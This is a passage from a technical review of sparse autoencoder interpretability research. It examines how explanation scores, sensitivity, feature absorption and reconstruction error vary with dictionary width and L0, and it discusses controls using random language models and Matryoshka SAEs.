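Rare latents are unlikely to have distorted this comparison. Korznikov and colleagues excluded latents that fired less than once per million tokens, a cutoff 20 times lower than 200 firings in 10 million. Dead latents made up only 0.1% of the fully trained SAE and at most 1% of the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder versions.

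The Soft-Frozen Decoder version is far from random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to rotate by about 37 degrees from its starting point. That is a large movement in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. After rotating that far, a direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to its starting point.

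Explanation scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Decoder version still trains the encoder, so freezing the decoder affects these scores indirectly, by changing which encoder is best for reconstruction. The Frozen Encoder version is therefore the more relevant control here, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The experiment shows that an SAE with heavily restricted decoder directions can score almost as well as an unrestricted one, but it doesn't show that random latents are as easy to explain as trained ones. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two widths is therefore weak evidence that one dictionary's directions are better than the other's.

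### Random language models

Another control keeps SAE training intact and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs trained on five variants of each model:

- the normal trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
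- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- the original model before any training
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents per SAE and was also the judge when those explanations were scored on fuzzing. The score was AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one.

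In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low. These low scores fit an earlier result from *Towards Monosemanticity*, where explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The control suggests why a random model can produce latents that are easy to explain. Each token has its own embedding, which is the same every time the token appears. Random layers transform these vectors but preserve some of the differences between them, so an SAE can still learn a latent that fires on one particular word. A latent that fires on *stop*, for example, is easy to describe as "the word *stop*". In the control, a word has no consistent vector, so this kind of latent has nothing to detect.

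To test how closely latents follow single tokens, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over the vocabulary. If $a_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest passages, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log a_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. Latents from the randomised models tended to have low entropy at every layer. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract concepts. So latents from trained and randomised models can differ in kind even when their explanation scores are similar.

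Karvonen and colleagues made a smaller comparison using detection. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one set on the model before its training and one set on the model after. The SAEs for the trained model had only slightly higher explanation scores than those for the untrained model, and both sets scored far higher than individual entries of the residual stream. The unbalanced test set may have narrowed the gap between the trained and untrained models, because a judge gets most random passages right for any rare latent from either model.

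Sparse probing separated the two models much more clearly. This test finds the latent that best identifies a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures its accuracy. The trained model's SAEs did significantly better. Its activations also contained more of this information to begin with, since a classifier using the whole residual stream was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the random model.

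### Comparing widths against a random model

If wider dictionaries contain more latents for single words, explanation scores could rise with width even in a random language model. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that scores rose with model size in the trained and randomised models but not in the control. Their SAEs had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, so width also rose with model size, from 32,768 in Pythia-70M to 262,144 in Pythia-6.9B. Every SAE had 32 latents active per token, so the mean firing frequency fell from 0.10% to 0.01%.

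Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in wider SAEs are more specific, which makes the judge's task easier. But model size changed along with width, so larger models could also be responsible.

A better test would vary width on one language model and subtract the score of its randomised version at each width. For a narrow dictionary of $n_1$ latents and a wide one of $n_2$, the gain that depends on the model's training is

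$$\big[S_{\text{trained}}(n_2) - S_{\text{random}}(n_2)\big] - \big[S_{\text{trained}}(n_1) - S_{\text{random}}(n_1)\big]$$

A difference near zero would mean that width raises scores just as much for an untrained language model. The same subtraction works for comparing two values of L0 at a fixed width.

Heap and colleagues come closest to this test. On Pythia-160M, they varied the SAE width from 12,288 to 98,304 latents and used L0 values of 16 and 32. They report that their results held across these settings, which suggests that training the language model did not matter much more in the wider or sparser SAEs. But Pythia-160M is a small model, and with 100 latents scored per SAE, a change of a few hundredths would be hard to detect.

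## Are explanations of rarer latents more specific?

Explanations of rarer latents are not necessarily more specific. As a dictionary gets wider, its latents fire less often, but their descriptions may stay just as broad, and the usual explanation scores barely reflect the mismatch. A 2025 study also found that latents in wider dictionaries more often don't fire on text that closely resembles the examples they do fire on. A latent can therefore be rare because its topic is narrow, or because it fires on only some of the text about a broader topic.

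### Narrow latents and narrow descriptions

After feature splitting, the eleven San Francisco latents probably each fire on a narrower set of texts than the original latent, but their descriptions may be no narrower. A narrow description can also be inaccurate, as "the Golden Gate Bridge" would be for a latent that also fires on the city's other landmarks.

Precision and recall measure these errors separately. If the judge uses a description to flag passages that should activate the latent, then

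$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged passages that activate the latent}}{\text{all flagged passages}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{flagged passages that activate the latent}}{\text{all passages that activate the latent}}$$

Overly broad descriptions have low precision, and overly narrow ones have low recall. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the token patterns that Gao and colleagues used as an explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were almost always right when they matched but missed 44% of the firings. The "buffer" description from Paulo and colleagues, which left out "buff" and Buffy, probably also had low recall.

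### Every "stop", or only some?

The opposite error, a description that is too broad, is harder to detect. In Gao and colleagues' "stop" example, a description that covers every "stop" gets a high simulation score. They warn that this failure becomes more severe as dictionaries grow and their latents become sparser and more specific. They didn't measure the trend for descriptions in English, because simulating enough passages with GPT-4 to estimate precision was too expensive.

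Detection includes inactive passages, but usually too few to expose the error. Suppose one passage in 200 contains "stop", and one in 4,000 contains it after a negative contraction. The description "the word *stop*" then has 100% recall and 5% precision. If the test uses 100 random inactive passages, there is a 62% chance that none contains "stop" and the description gets a perfect score. With ten passages, as in SAEBench, the chance is 95%.

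When a latent is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a judge's flags wrong. For example, a judge that recognises 80% of active passages and wrongly flags 5% of inactive ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.875. If one passage in 1,000 activates the latent, then 100,000 passages include 100 active ones, of which the judge flags 80. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive passages, so only about 1.6% of its 5,075 flags are correct.

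| Passages that activate the latent | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.875 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.875 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.875 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.875 | 0.16% |

If one passage in 1,000 is active, at least half of the judge's flags will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about one inactive passage in 1,250. A test with 100 inactive passages can't measure a rate that low. Even if the judge made no mistakes on those 100, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, in which case only 2.6% of its flags would be correct.

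A broad explanation with low precision can still help a reader partly understand why a latent fired on a given passage, but it is a poor guide to which other passages will activate the latent.

### How scores can rise without better precision

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) analyses a simplified setting in which a neuron fires exactly when a concept is present. In this setting, how often the concept occurs strongly affects whether most metrics can distinguish the correct concept from versions with missing or extra cases.

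For a rare latent, balanced accuracy penalizes missed activations much more than false positives. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 1,000. A description that matches half of those passages and no others scores 0.75. A description that matches all of them, plus an equal number of passages where it doesn't fire, scores 0.9995. Halving recall therefore lowers the score about 500 times as much as halving precision.

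This affects comparisons between widths. The table compares a hypothetical latent from a narrow dictionary with one from a dictionary eight times as wide. The second latent fires on one-eighth as many passages. Recall is 80% throughout.

| Latent and description | Passages that activate it | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dictionary | 2% | 20% | 0.87 |
| Wide dictionary, description also eight times narrower | 0.25% | 20% | 0.90 |
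| Wide dictionary, description just as broad as before | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0.86 |

If the description stays the same, its precision falls to an eighth, but its score drops by less than 0.01. If the description narrows along with the latent, it is no more precise than before but scores 0.03 higher.

That is close to the 0.04 gain on detection that Paulo and colleagues found for an eightfold increase in width. Their gain could therefore arise because descriptions narrow about as fast as the latents, without becoming more precise, or because recall improves, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

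### Inactive passages that almost fit

A harder test would use inactive passages that resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues explain that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data, so random inactive passages are very diverse and rarely contain the token that activates the latent. Testing on such passages can't distinguish a latent that fires on a word in general from one that fires on it only in a certain context.

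They suggest finding counterexamples through latents with similar decoder directions. The "stop" latent might have a neighbour that fires on "bus stop". The description "the word *stop*" fits passages from both, so a judge could only guess between them. Paulo and colleagues cite two 2024 projects in which a significant share of descriptions did not distinguish between very similar latents.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar text, though, as Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and for possessives show. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, instead proposes choosing neighbours that fire on many of the same texts. For a latent $f$ with a set $D(f)$ of $k$ such neighbours, the proposed score is

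$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} P\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

Here $t^+$ is a text on which $f$ fires and its neighbour $g$ doesn't, $t^-$ is a text on which only $g$ fires, and $J$ is the judge's estimate of whether $f$ fires on a text, based on the description of $f$. A description that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection.

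McCann didn't run this test, but did measure how often latents share a label, using 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 latents. The researchers sometimes noted differences that the label left out, such as firing mainly in algebra or in scientific text.

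These numbers probably overstate the confusion within a single dictionary. The 101 latents came from two language models and 18 layers, and latents in different layers can reasonably have the same label. The most common labels are also mostly about grammar, so the sample may not be typical. But ten latents labelled "she" all came from the same layer and component, and the label can't tell them apart.

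Wider dictionaries need more specific descriptions to keep this problem from growing. Identifying one latent among 16,384 takes 14 bits, and one among 131,072 takes 17. If explainers kept using the same set of labels, each label would cover eight times as many latents on average in the larger dictionary.

McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide a description's detection score by the number of latents that share it. This would penalise wide dictionaries whose descriptions repeat, but an explainer could avoid the penalty by rewording a description without making it more specific.

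According to McCann, Ma and colleagues also address overly broad descriptions, using inactive passages that are close in meaning to the active ones. Comparing widths with any such test needs care, because a latent in a wider dictionary may have closer neighbours, which could make the test harder and lower its score. Researchers could avoid this by using the same near-miss passages for a broad latent and for the narrower latents that replace it.

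Another way to expose an overly broad description is to write new text from it and see whether the latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe latents, gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions. The site's description of one latent was about instructions for web development, but texts written from it didn't activate the latent at all. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its objects, activated the latent strongly. This example was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so it doesn't show how common overly broad descriptions are.

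### Does the latent fire on similar text?

These tests take the latent's behaviour as given and check whether the description matches it. But the latent can also be unreliable. If a latent fires on only half of the passages about watermelons, there may be no short description that distinguishes that half from the rest.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure this kind of reliability without a description:

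1. They collect 15 passages that activate a latent, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong ones. Each passage keeps ten tokens on either side of the token that fired.
2. They give the passages to GPT-4.1 mini, with the active tokens marked, and ask for new texts that share the same traits and vary in the same ways.
3. They run the language model and the SAE on ten of these new texts.
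4. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

In early trials, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some descriptions were too general and imprecise, which fits the warning about "stop".

The new texts must resemble the originals, or a low sensitivity would only reflect poor writing by GPT-4.1 mini. To check this, people rated 62 new texts that had failed to activate their latent, without knowing which ones had failed. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the latent's activating examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

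Tian and colleagues first studied a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested latents that had an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of their new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. So a good explanation score doesn't guarantee a reliable latent, although most of these latents were reliable.

They then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 at one million, so the share of similar texts that failed to activate the latent roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%.

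Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. When Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies, sensitivity still fell with width. Within the million-latent SAE, sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with frequency (−0.06), at least among latents frequent enough to test.

However, the comparison leaves out many latents, especially at larger widths. Tian and colleagues kept a latent only if at least 90% of its shortened passages still activated it. This rule excluded 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at one million. The excluded latents may need longer context or may be unreliable in other ways. The decline with width appeared at every cutoff the researchers tried, but the exact averages describe only a minority of the latents in the widest dictionaries.

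Some of the remaining failures may come from missing context. In about 30% of the new texts, at most five tokens came before the one meant to activate the latent, and latents failed more often when the preceding context was short. If latents in wider dictionaries depend more on context, short texts would make them look less sensitive than they are.

Tian and colleagues also report that sensitivity declines with width across the narrower SAEs from SAEBench, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, in all seven designs. But a column in their appendix lists an average sensitivity of about 0.98 after exclusions at every width, which is hard to reconcile with a decline. That column may instead give the share of shortened passages that activate the latent, since the exclusion rule keeps that share at 0.9 or above. Until someone clarifies this, the Gemma Scope comparison is the stronger evidence.

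### Adding a word can silence a latent

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, test reliability with much smaller changes to the text. They start with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and add up to five adjectives before the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the latents active on "shovel" to stay active. If $A_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun in the original sentence and $A_k$ is the set after adding $k$ adjectives, the share that falls silent is

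$$R_k = \frac{|A_0 \setminus A_k|}{|A_0|}$$

Across 200 such sequences, they found a substantial mismatch between how much people would say the concept had changed and how much the set of active latents changed. Some of this mismatch may be legitimate, because a language model can represent a noun differently after an adjective.

A strict limit on L0 can also force latents to turn off. In a TopK SAE, if "yellow" activates a new latent on the word "shovel", another must turn off. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity was higher in SAEs with a higher L0, which would fit this explanation. Absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one, could also cause missed firings.

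### Why both trends can hold

Explanation scores can rise with width while sensitivity falls because detection hardly tests sensitivity. By definition, the latent fired on every active passage. A passage that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the latent can appear only among the inactive passages, and a random sample of those almost never includes one.

Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions watermelons and the latent fires on half of them. The description "watermelons" then has perfect recall but only 50% precision. A test with 100 random inactive passages has about a 5% chance of including one that mentions watermelons. If it includes none, the description scores 1.00. By the same arithmetic, a fall in sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.86 would lower the expected balanced accuracy by less than 0.0001, too little to offset a gain of 0.03 or 0.04 from other causes.

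Lower sensitivity could help explanation scores. If a latent fires only on the clearest examples of its topic, its active passages will have more in common and be easier to describe. This might be why a lower L0 tends to go with higher explanation scores but lower sensitivity. But among individual latents in the million-latent SAE, the more sensitive ones tended to have higher explanation scores, with a correlation of 0.24.

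Researchers could combine the two measures by using the new texts that failed to activate a latent as inactive passages in a detection test. A description such as "watermelons" would then lose points for every watermelon passage that did not activate the latent. The score would no longer show whether errors came from the description or the latent, but it would measure how well a reader could predict the latent's activity from its description.

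## What is lost when a dictionary is made wider or sparser?

Lowering L0 tends to raise explanation scores but makes the reconstruction less accurate. A wider dictionary usually improves both scores and reconstruction, but it takes far more computing power to train and often separates concepts less cleanly, especially general ones. For example, a latent for words that begin with S may stop firing on some of those words because narrower latents fire on them instead.

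### Reconstruction error by width and L0

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4's activations. With $n$ latents in total and $k$ active on each token, the error is

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

They measure error relative to always predicting the mean activation, so an error of 0.42 means that the SAE misses 42% of the variation.

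The first term is the part of the error that a wider dictionary can reduce. Its size depends on $\alpha = -0.50$, on the separate contributions of $k$ and $n$ ($\beta_k = 0.26$ and $\beta_n = -0.017$), and on their interaction, $\gamma = -0.042$, which makes extra width help more when more latents are active. The term shrinks as $n^{-0.16}$ at $k = 32$, or by about 11% with each doubling of width, and as $n^{-0.22}$ at $k = 128$, or by about 14%.

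The second term doesn't contain $n$, so it is the error that remains at any width. The constant $\zeta = -1.32$ sets its size, and $\eta = -0.085$ makes it fall slowly as $k$ rises.

| Width | Active latents | Error that width can reduce | Error that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 2,097,152 | 32 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

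According to the formula, activating four times as many latents lowers the error about as much as making the dictionary 16 times wider. But training the wider dictionary takes an estimated $16^{1.65}$, or almost 100, times as much computation. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, and the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to $n$.

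The formula holds only for small $k$, and the reason for its second term, an error floor, is unclear. Gao and colleagues expected no floor, since a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything, but including one made the fit much better. They suspect that activations contain some noise with little or no structure. When they trained SAEs on random vectors, error fell only as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for activations from GPT-2 small. The apparent floor could therefore be a very slow decline in error.

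Even with a 16-million-latent SAE, replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions made GPT-4 predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues could not train this SAE to convergence, so longer training might have reduced the gap.

### Perfect reconstruction with nothing to learn from it

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they prefer the SAE with the lower error at the same L0. This comparison fails in the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary, which could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with one active latent by having a latent for every possible direction. Gao and colleagues point out that such a dictionary would have no structure. The active latent would identify the vector but not what it shares with other vectors.

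No real dictionary comes near this limit. If activations were spread evenly over the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, reaching an error of 10% with one active latent would take more than $10^{380}$ latents. The same effect still makes comparisons between ordinary widths less fair, because the choice of active latents carries information. Specifying which 32 of 131,072 latents are active takes about 426 bits, while specifying 32 of 2,097,152 takes about 554. The extra bits can reduce the wider SAE's error even if its latents match the model's concepts no better than the narrower SAE's do.

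A small version of the problem arises when independent concepts occur together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a latent for "red triangle" replacing separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Suppose a text describes objects in ten colours and ten shapes. A dictionary with 20 latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents per object, whereas a dictionary with 100 latents, one for each combination, needs only one.

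The 100 combined latents might get excellent explanation scores, since "red triangles" is a simple and accurate description. But the dictionary would have no single latent for red, and anyone studying how the model uses colour would have to find ten latents for each colour. A wide dictionary has room for these combined latents, and pressure for a low L0 makes them more likely.

### How absorption arises

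Absorption is a related problem that affects concepts in a hierarchy. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain it with the word "short", which always begins with S. Let $f_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ its direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. In this simplified picture, the activation vector is $f_1$ for most S words and $f_1 + f_2$ for "short". Two latents can represent these vectors in either of two ways:

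| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| The S latent fires on | Every S word | Every S word except "short" |
| The "short" latent adds | $f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |
| Latents active on "sand" | 1 | 1 |
| Latents active on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both arrangements reconstruct every word perfectly, but training favours absorption because it uses fewer active latents. As a result, the S latent has an exception that nobody would guess from its description.

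An SAE can also move gradually from one arrangement to the other. Chanin and colleagues describe the amount of absorption with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. On "short", the S latent has activation $1 - \delta$ and the "short" latent, whose decoder direction is now $f_2 + \delta f_1$, has activation 1. The reconstruction doesn't change:

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

If "short" makes up a share $p_s$ of tokens and other S words a share $p_o$, the average L1 penalty from these two latents is proportional to

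$$p_s(2-\delta) + p_o$$

More absorption always lowers this penalty. The calculation lets the second decoder direction grow longer than one, which many training methods prevent. With its length fixed at one, the total activation on "short" is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so the incentive for absorption is weaker but still present.

Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. When one concept occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared. Absorption also appeared without a strict hierarchy. When the specific concept occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00.

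They also found the "short" exception in Gemma 2 2B. In an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent fires on most tokens that begin with S but does not fire on "short". A latent for variants of that word fires instead. The S component of the "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as large as the main S latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

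To check that the model uses the S component of the "short" latent's direction, the researchers prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and removed the latent. The model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. Removing the latent had no significant effect when they had already taken the S component out of its direction.

A wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, and so more chances for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues saw this in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent stopped firing on Lily and Sue, which had latents of their own.

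In Gemma 2 2B, absorption increased with sparsity and as width grew from 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Chanin and colleagues report that the first-letter latents of sparse SAEs had high precision but low recall. In dense SAEs, which have a higher L0, recall was high but precision was low, so the latents missed fewer words but fired on more words that began with other letters.

### Can a few latents isolate a concept?

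Karvonen and colleagues included absorption in SAEBench, along with three other tests of whether latents separate concepts:

- Their absorption score is the share of the SAE's first-letter information that comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter.
- Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents for a misleading cue makes a biased classifier better at its intended task.
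- Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one category harms the classifier for that category and spares the others.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering another, such as the language its people speak.

| Measure | Effect of a wider dictionary | Effect of a higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs | Better |
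| Spurious correlation removal | Worse in most designs | Sometimes best at moderate L0 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worse in Gemma Scope | Better, especially above 400 |
| RAVEL | No trend described | Better, especially above 400 |

Wider Gemma Scope SAEs did worse on absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, even though they recovered more of the loss and had better explanation scores.

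With the benchmark's settings, any other active latent that points even slightly in the letter's direction can count as absorbing it. Such overlaps could inflate the absorption score, but they are unlikely to cause its trend with L0. A higher L0 means more active latents and therefore more overlaps, yet measured absorption falls as L0 rises.

For spurious correlation removal, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then delete the 20 latents most relevant to gender and test the classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. If $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are its accuracies before and after the deletion, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession,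 the score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the best possible is 95%, the score is 15/35, or 0.43. Targeted probe perturbation is simpler to calculate. If deleting the latents for dentists lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by 2 points on average, the score is 0.18.

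The higher scores at high L0 surprised the researchers. They suggest that a very sparse code forces several concepts into one latent, as with "red triangle". More accurate reconstruction could also explain part of the difference. In RAVEL, the altered reconstruction replaces the model's activation with no correction for what the SAE missed, so a poor reconstruction can lower the score directly. In targeted probe perturbation, the researchers normally add the missing part back, so any information about the category in that part survives the deletion. An SAE with a high L0 therefore has an advantage in both tests, even if its latents are no better separated.

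The pattern may also depend on the language model. Measures that rely on labelled concepts gave substantially different results on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions or spelling less well.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that wider dictionaries for GPT-2 small generally did better at sparse probing on a set of 61 labelled tasks. The results are compatible, because probing needs only one good latent and a wider dictionary has more candidates. Deleting a concept is harder because every latent that carries it must be deleted.

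### Does a fixed number of deletions explain the decline?

The benchmark for spurious correlation removal deletes the same number of latents at every width. Twenty latents are 0.12% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents but only 0.03% of one with 65,536, so the wider SAE might score lower just because the test deletes a smaller share of its latents.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that the decline persists across deletions of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents. Designs without a hierarchy still generally did worse at the larger of the two widths, though the plain ReLU SAE improved from the lowest scores of any design.

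This reply shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of 20, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If each gender latent split into four, the wider SAE should need four times as many deletions for the same effect. A more direct test would compare 5 deletions in the narrower SAE with 20 in the wider one. Equal scores would suggest that the concept is just as separable but spread over more latents. Lower scores in the wider SAE would suggest a further problem, such as gender information absorbed into latents for particular names or jobs.

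Even if splitting explained everything, it would still be a practical problem. Karvonen and colleagues chose 20 latents because a person can reasonably inspect that many, and that limit stays the same when the dictionary gets wider.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs try to keep general latents intact in a wide dictionary. Like the Russian dolls they are named after, they contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Bussmann and colleagues used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each dictionary includes all the latents of the smaller ones and must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

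$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

The first 2,048 latents are used in all five reconstructions, so training pushes them towards general concepts that are useful on many tokens, while later latents can specialise.

Nesting also penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the S latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary's reconstruction misses only $f_2$, for a squared error of 1. If a later latent has absorbed the word and the S latent does not fire, that reconstruction misses both directions, for a squared error of 2.

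*HiPACE* (2026), a later theoretical study, reaches a similar conclusion. In its simplified model, once the smallest dictionary has learned the general direction, a specific latent fires only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. However, the study has to assume that the smallest dictionary learns the general direction, which is much of what one would want to prove.

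Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same width on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the results at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation explained | 72% | 70% |
| Relative training time | 1 | About 1.5 |

Absorption fell by about 90%, while reconstruction got only slightly worse, by two percentage points. As a rough comparison, the GPT-4 formula predicts that halving a dictionary of 131,072 latents at $k = 32$ raises the error slightly more, by 0.026. At higher L0 values, the language model also predicted text about equally well with either reconstruction.

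Explanation scores were similar for the two designs, so they barely reflected the large difference in absorption. Matryoshka SAEs did much better on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

The general latents fire much more often than the specialised ones. In another Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents made up 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token. Each of them fired on 0.95% of tokens on average, compared with 0.03% for the rest. But they are only 6% of the dictionary, so they hardly affect its unweighted average explanation score. Scoring each group separately would show whether the general latents are harder to explain.

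Bussmann and colleagues found that using three nested dictionaries instead of five improved loss recovered but increased absorption. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but loss recovered and explanation scores were significantly worse. Nesting also can't stop a specific latent from absorbing a general one in the same group, because every reconstruction includes either both or neither. The last group alone holds 34,816 of the 65,536 latents.

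Matryoshka SAEs don't have these advantages in every setting. Karvonen and colleagues found that they were often no better than other designs at L0 values above 200. On a small model trained to play chess, they were about as good as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear when researchers retrain the SAE or change its sparsity.

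## Is there a best width and L0?

No single width or L0 is best for every purpose. SAEBench's results suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but the correct L0 for the same layer of the same model is 200 to 250 according to a 2025 argument based partly on artificial data. There may be no correct width, because narrow dictionaries miss some concepts and blend the ones they represent, while wide dictionaries combine concepts that a narrower one keeps apart.

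### A compromise between measures

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Explanation scores are often better at a low L0, while reconstruction and results on most tests of concept separation are better at a high one. Sparse probing results are sometimes best in between.

The recommendation is based on results from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, mainly at a width of 65,000, and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The measures that use labelled concepts showed a different pattern on Pythia, so much of the evidence for this range comes from one layer of one model.

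The best width and L0 also depend on how much each measure matters to the user. Karvonen and colleagues warn that any single combined score would need arbitrary weights. Someone who cares only about explanation scores might choose an L0 below 50, while someone who wants to remove one concept without disturbing others might choose one above 400.

### Choosing the shortest description

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes a rule to replace this judgement. The paper treats an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender must specify which latents are active and how strongly. By this rule, the best SAE among those with the same reconstruction error is the one that needs the fewest bits.

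Picking out one latent among $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits. If each activation strength takes another $B$ bits, the description length per token is at most about

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

A lower L0 reduces the number of bits needed to describe the model's activations, but a wider dictionary increases the number needed to identify each active latent. For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, the description takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the model's 768 activations directly.

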